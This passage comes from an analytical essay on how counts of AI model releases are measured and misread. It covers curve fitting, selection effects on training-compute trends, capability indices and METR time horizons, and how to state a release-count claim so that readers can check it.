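| 2000–2024 | 112 | 124 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the rows cover different amounts of data. By a common rule of thumb, a gap of more than ten between two scores is very strong evidence. Here the gap is 12 in favour of the straight line, but when ten earlier years are added, it is 12 in favour of the exponential.

Both results depend on the years with the worst coverage, and the criterion does not correct for missing data. The number of models with an estimate has dipped since 2021, which counts against an exponential curve because the curve should be steepest in those years, but Epoch AI thinks most of the dip comes from missing data. The low counts before 2010 favor an exponential curve, since a straight line can't stay low for a decade and then climb. But Epoch AI describes its coverage of that period as quite sparse, so some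 of those counts may be too low.

Epoch AI chose the exponential for its median scenario, partly because the number of AI papers has grown exponentially. That is weak support, because papers can multiply without a matching rise in models that set records or attract a million users. The choice matters a great deal by 2030:

| Assumption about models with a compute estimate | Models released in 2030 |
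|---|---|
| Three or four more each year | 68 |
| 18% growth a year, the trend since 2010 | 162 |
| 25% growth a year, the trend for 2010–2021 | 310 |

The yearly totals for all notable models, including variants, are just as ambiguous. An exponential curve fitted to the 2014–2025 totals in the February 2026 copy used by Stanford HAI grows by 12% a year, while a straight line fitted to the same totals rises by about seven models a year. Both are off by 12 or 13 models in a typical year, but the exponential curve projects about 206 models for 2030 and the line about 143.

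The measured growth rate depends heavily on which two years are compared. In that copy, the total grew by 26% a year from 2018 to 2023 and by 10% a year from 2014 to 2025, but shrank by 11% a year from 2023 to 2025.

The 12% path implies 88 notable base models for 2025, which so far looks a little high. The AI Index's corrected total for that year was 102, including variants. Removing a fifth to a third of those models to exclude variants, as for 2023, leaves 68 to 82. Late additions could still close the gap.

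### Did releases double in 2023?

The number of foundation models in Ecosystem Graphs rose 107%, from 72 in 2022 to 149 in 2023. The number of notable models in the March 2025 copy used by Stanford HAI rose 22%, from 86 to 105. Someone could cite these figures as evidence of either explosive or steady growth, depending on which count they chose.

The Stanford AI Index figures on access explain most of the increase in foundation models:

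| Access | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 32 | 98 | +66 |
| Limited, usually through an API | 12 | 23 | +11 |
| Developer only | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 149 | +77 |

Open-weight models account for 66 of the 77 extra models, so the doubling strongly suggests that developers were publishing many more models for others to download. It is weak evidence that original training also doubled, because an open model can be a version of another model fine-tuned with little compute, and the AI Index doesn't report how many were.

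The launch of Ecosystem Graphs in March 2023 may also have exaggerated the growth. Its maintainers had to find 2022 models after the fact but could track most 2023 models as they were released. Minor models that people had already forgotten would therefore be missing mainly from the 2022 count.

The AI Index also reports growth by a factor of nearly 38 since 2019. The 2019 count was only four models, so finding four more from that year would halve the factor. The yearly growth rate was falling, since the total had risen by 167% between 2021 and 2022.

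For notable models, reporting lag probably makes 22% too low, and the later copy gives 31%. Even a complete list would probably grow more slowly than the number of developers, because many models qualify by setting a record and most attempts fail. Suppose that a number of equally good developers, *n*, publish results on a new benchmark in random order. The expected number of records, counting the first result as one, is:

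1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

With 10 developers, that comes to 2.9 records, and with 20, 3.6, so doubling the number of developers adds only about a quarter more records. Real progress and new benchmarks also add records, so the count depends partly on how many tasks researchers choose to compete on.

Since 2023, the gap between broad and narrow lists has widened. Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face tripled, while the number of notable models released in 2025 was below the 2023 figure in both copies of the data used for the 2026 edition. The rise in uploads doesn't mean that more models are reaching the frontier.

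### How selection affects growth in training compute

Training compute has grown at a much steadier rate. Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled every six months in the years after 2010, which is fourfold growth a year. In 2024, Epoch AI put the rate at four to five times a year and found similar growth among the top-ten frontier models and recent large language models.

The latest estimates are in the same range. Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold growth a year since 2010 for AI models generally. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives fivefold growth since 2020 for language models in the top five by compute.

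| Models included | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone models, 2022 study | 2010 to early 2022 | About 4-fold | 6 months |
| Notable, frontier and recent language models, 2024 estimate | 2010–2024 | 4- to 5-fold | 5–6 months |
| AI models generally | Since 2010 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| Top-five language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

These rates may not really differ, because Epoch AI's 90% range for language models is fourfold to sixfold growth a year. The uncertainty still matters over longer periods, because after six years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 4,100 and sixfold growth by about 46,700.

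The agreement is reassuring because the selection rule could have made a large difference. Suppose that half the models on a list come from leading companies and use five times as much compute each year, while the rest come from smaller groups and use three times as much. Researchers fit these trends to the logarithm of compute, so the combined rate is the geometric mean:

√(5 × 3) ≈ 3.9

Dropping the smaller groups would raise the measured rate from 3.9 to 5, although no developer had done anything differently.

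A change in the mix of developers can make average training compute appear to grow even when neither universities nor companies use more per model. Suppose university models always use 10^22 FLOP and company models always use 10^24. If companies' share of the list rises from half to nine tenths, the geometric mean rises from 10^23 to 10^23.8 FLOP, more than sixfold. Epoch AI's cost criterion could have a similar effect, since it selects models partly on the quantity the trend is meant to measure. If the minimum cost rises with the cost of frontier models, it keeps excluding cheap models that would have made the trend less steep.

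The top-ten rule largely avoids these problems because it excludes small models. It has a milder bias, because each new entrant must be larger than the tenth-largest run to date, and that threshold never falls. The trend would therefore slope upwards even if developers chose the size of each run at random from an unchanging range. But this effect would soon fade and couldn't produce fivefold growth year after year.

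The start date probably matters more for language models. Before 2020, developers were moving from fairly small language models to some of the largest training runs in any field. A trend that includes those years combines language models' catching up with other fields and the growth of the frontier.

Tracking only the largest known training run gives a very uneven trend. The record grew about 13-fold from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Grok 4 in July 2025, but didn't quite double over a similar period from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A journalist who looked only at the latest two records would conclude that growth had collapsed. Growth would also appear to have collapsed if there were a larger run whose size no outsider could estimate.

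Secrecy has already distorted the related trend in parameter counts. Stanford HAI notes that reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but leading developers have stopped disclosing theirs, so the trend mostly reflects the companies that still do.

Readers can also confuse the compute used in a training run with the world's supply of computing power. Stanford HAI's overview reports that "the computing power behind these models" has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. That figure measures the total capacity of AI chips, which developers also use for experiments and for running finished models, so it doesn't contradict fivefold growth in the largest training runs.

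### Does the number of releases track progress?

The Epoch Capabilities Index sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows Epoch AI's figure for the highest score reached by the end of each year, alongside the number of notable models in the AI Index's April 2026 copy.

| Year | Notable models released | Highest score by year's end | Rise during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
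| 2023 | 119 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | – |
| 2024 | 98 | 142.7 (o1) | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 102 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 12.4 |

In 2024, the release count fell by 18% while the best score made its largest gain. In 2025, the count barely changed and the best score rose by another 12 points. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 174, but the two scores may not be comparable because Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, includes a change of method on 4 November 2026.

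Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models without reasoning, the rate is six points a year. Release counts can't reflect this difference because every model adds one to the total, with or without reasoning.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The last two rates equal growth of about sevenfold and 17-fold a year.

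The price of a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that it has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an academic study, gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question, a decline that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts at roughly 725-fold. This example is far from typical, since the price would have fallen only about 40-fold at the average rate.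 The earlier model was probably o3-mini rather than o3, because Epoch AI's index dates o3-mini to 31 January 2025 and o3 to April.

Luna is the lowest-scoring of the three GPT-5.6 models. A list that keeps only the model with the most training compute in each family would probably omit Luna, and so leave out some of the best evidence of falling prices.

#### The limits of the other measures

Capability measures don't need a complete list of models, but they also have weaknesses. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%. METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

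The newest models are also too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a result, and METR advises readers not to treat its coverage as complete.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The fourth, based on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration focus on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. In November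 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Still, the measures all show that models improved substantially in 2024 and 2025, so a flat release count is no reason to think progress had stalled.

### More frequent, smaller releases

Suppose a company's best model improves by 12 index points a year. If the company releases one model a year, a list of record-setting models gains one entry. If it releases an update every month, the list could gain 12 entries for the same improvement.

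Something like this happened between 2024 and 2025. The best score on the Capabilities Index rose less in 2025, yet more models set a new high:

| Period | Models that set a new high | Average gain per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| 2025 | 7 | 1.8 points |
| January to early August 2026 | 4 | 1.9 points |

Two of the seven record-setters in 2025, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, gained less than half a point each, well within the margin of error. Under a rule that includes every record-setter, they count as much as o1, which gained six points.

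More frequent releases can also distort capability trends. In the example, if a company releases once a year, its public model is on average six points behind the best model it could release. With monthly releases, the average gap is half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore adds 5.5 points to the public model's average score, which looks like acceleration.

Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive record scores, so that the best score rose gradually instead of jumping on release days. It also ran the analysis on the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. Its broad conclusions held in both checks.

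Release counts have no equally simple correction. One option is to count a model only if it beats the last counted model by at least five points on the index. Starting from GPT-4, that gives two models in 2024, two in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026. This count follows progress only because it restates the index in coarser units.

### Counting developers

Release counts are more useful as a sign of how many organisations can compete. Epoch AI recommends forecasting the number of developers for that purpose. A yearly total of models is a rough substitute for that number because it also rises when the same companies release more often.

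Counting organisations instead of models removes much of that problem. In the first version of the AI Index's 2025 figures, at least 20 organisations contributed to a notable model. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together had 42 of the 95 models. Merging OpenAI's variants would lower the number of models but not the number of organisations.

Organisations on a notable list may still be far behind the leaders. The Capabilities Index makes it possible to count only developers whose best model was close to the highest score on a given date:

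| Date | Highest score | Developers within 5 points | Developers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2024 | 130.0 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 August 2025 | 147.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 August 2026 | 162.5 | 2 | 8 |

The wider group hardly changed in size, while the narrower one shrank to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese company Moonshot missed the narrower group by 0.15 points, much less than the margin of error, so the true number could easily be three. The comparison with 2024 also needs care because progress at the frontier has sped up. Five points now represents about four months of progress, down from about ten, so a developer could stay the same number of months behind the frontier and still drop out of the group.

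Neither column can be calculated from the yearly number of notable models, which was about the same in 2024 and 2025. But release lists are still useful for fields and periods without shared benchmarks, because they cover early neural networks and specialised models for weather or biology, which the index doesn't rank.

### Making a trend claim checkable

Readers can check a claim about release counts only if it identifies the database, the date of the copy used, what counts as one model, the criteria for including a model, and how the author treated the latest year. Stanford HAI's statement that "fewer notable models were released than the year before" could be rewritten to include most of these details, which are available but missing from the sentence people quote.

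| Detail | In the AI Index's 2026 edition | Needed in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| List | Named in the chapter | Epoch AI's notable models |
| Date of the copy | In a footnote | 12 February 2026 |
| Unit | No rule for variants | Versions from one family can count separately |
| Admission rule | Three example criteria | Any one criterion is enough, including cost or use |
| Latest year | A general warning that totals may change | The 2025 total is provisional |

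With those details, the claim would read:

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI's database contained 95 notable models released in 2025 and 98 released in 2024. A model is notable if it meets at least one of several criteria, such as record performance, many citations, a high training cost or more than a million monthly users. Versions from the same family can count separately. The 2025 total is provisional because Epoch AI had only six weeks after the year ended to find and assess that year's models.

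This version leaves out the claim that releases fell, because a gap of three models is smaller than the usual number of late additions. It was therefore still true after the April correction raised the 2025 total above 2024's.
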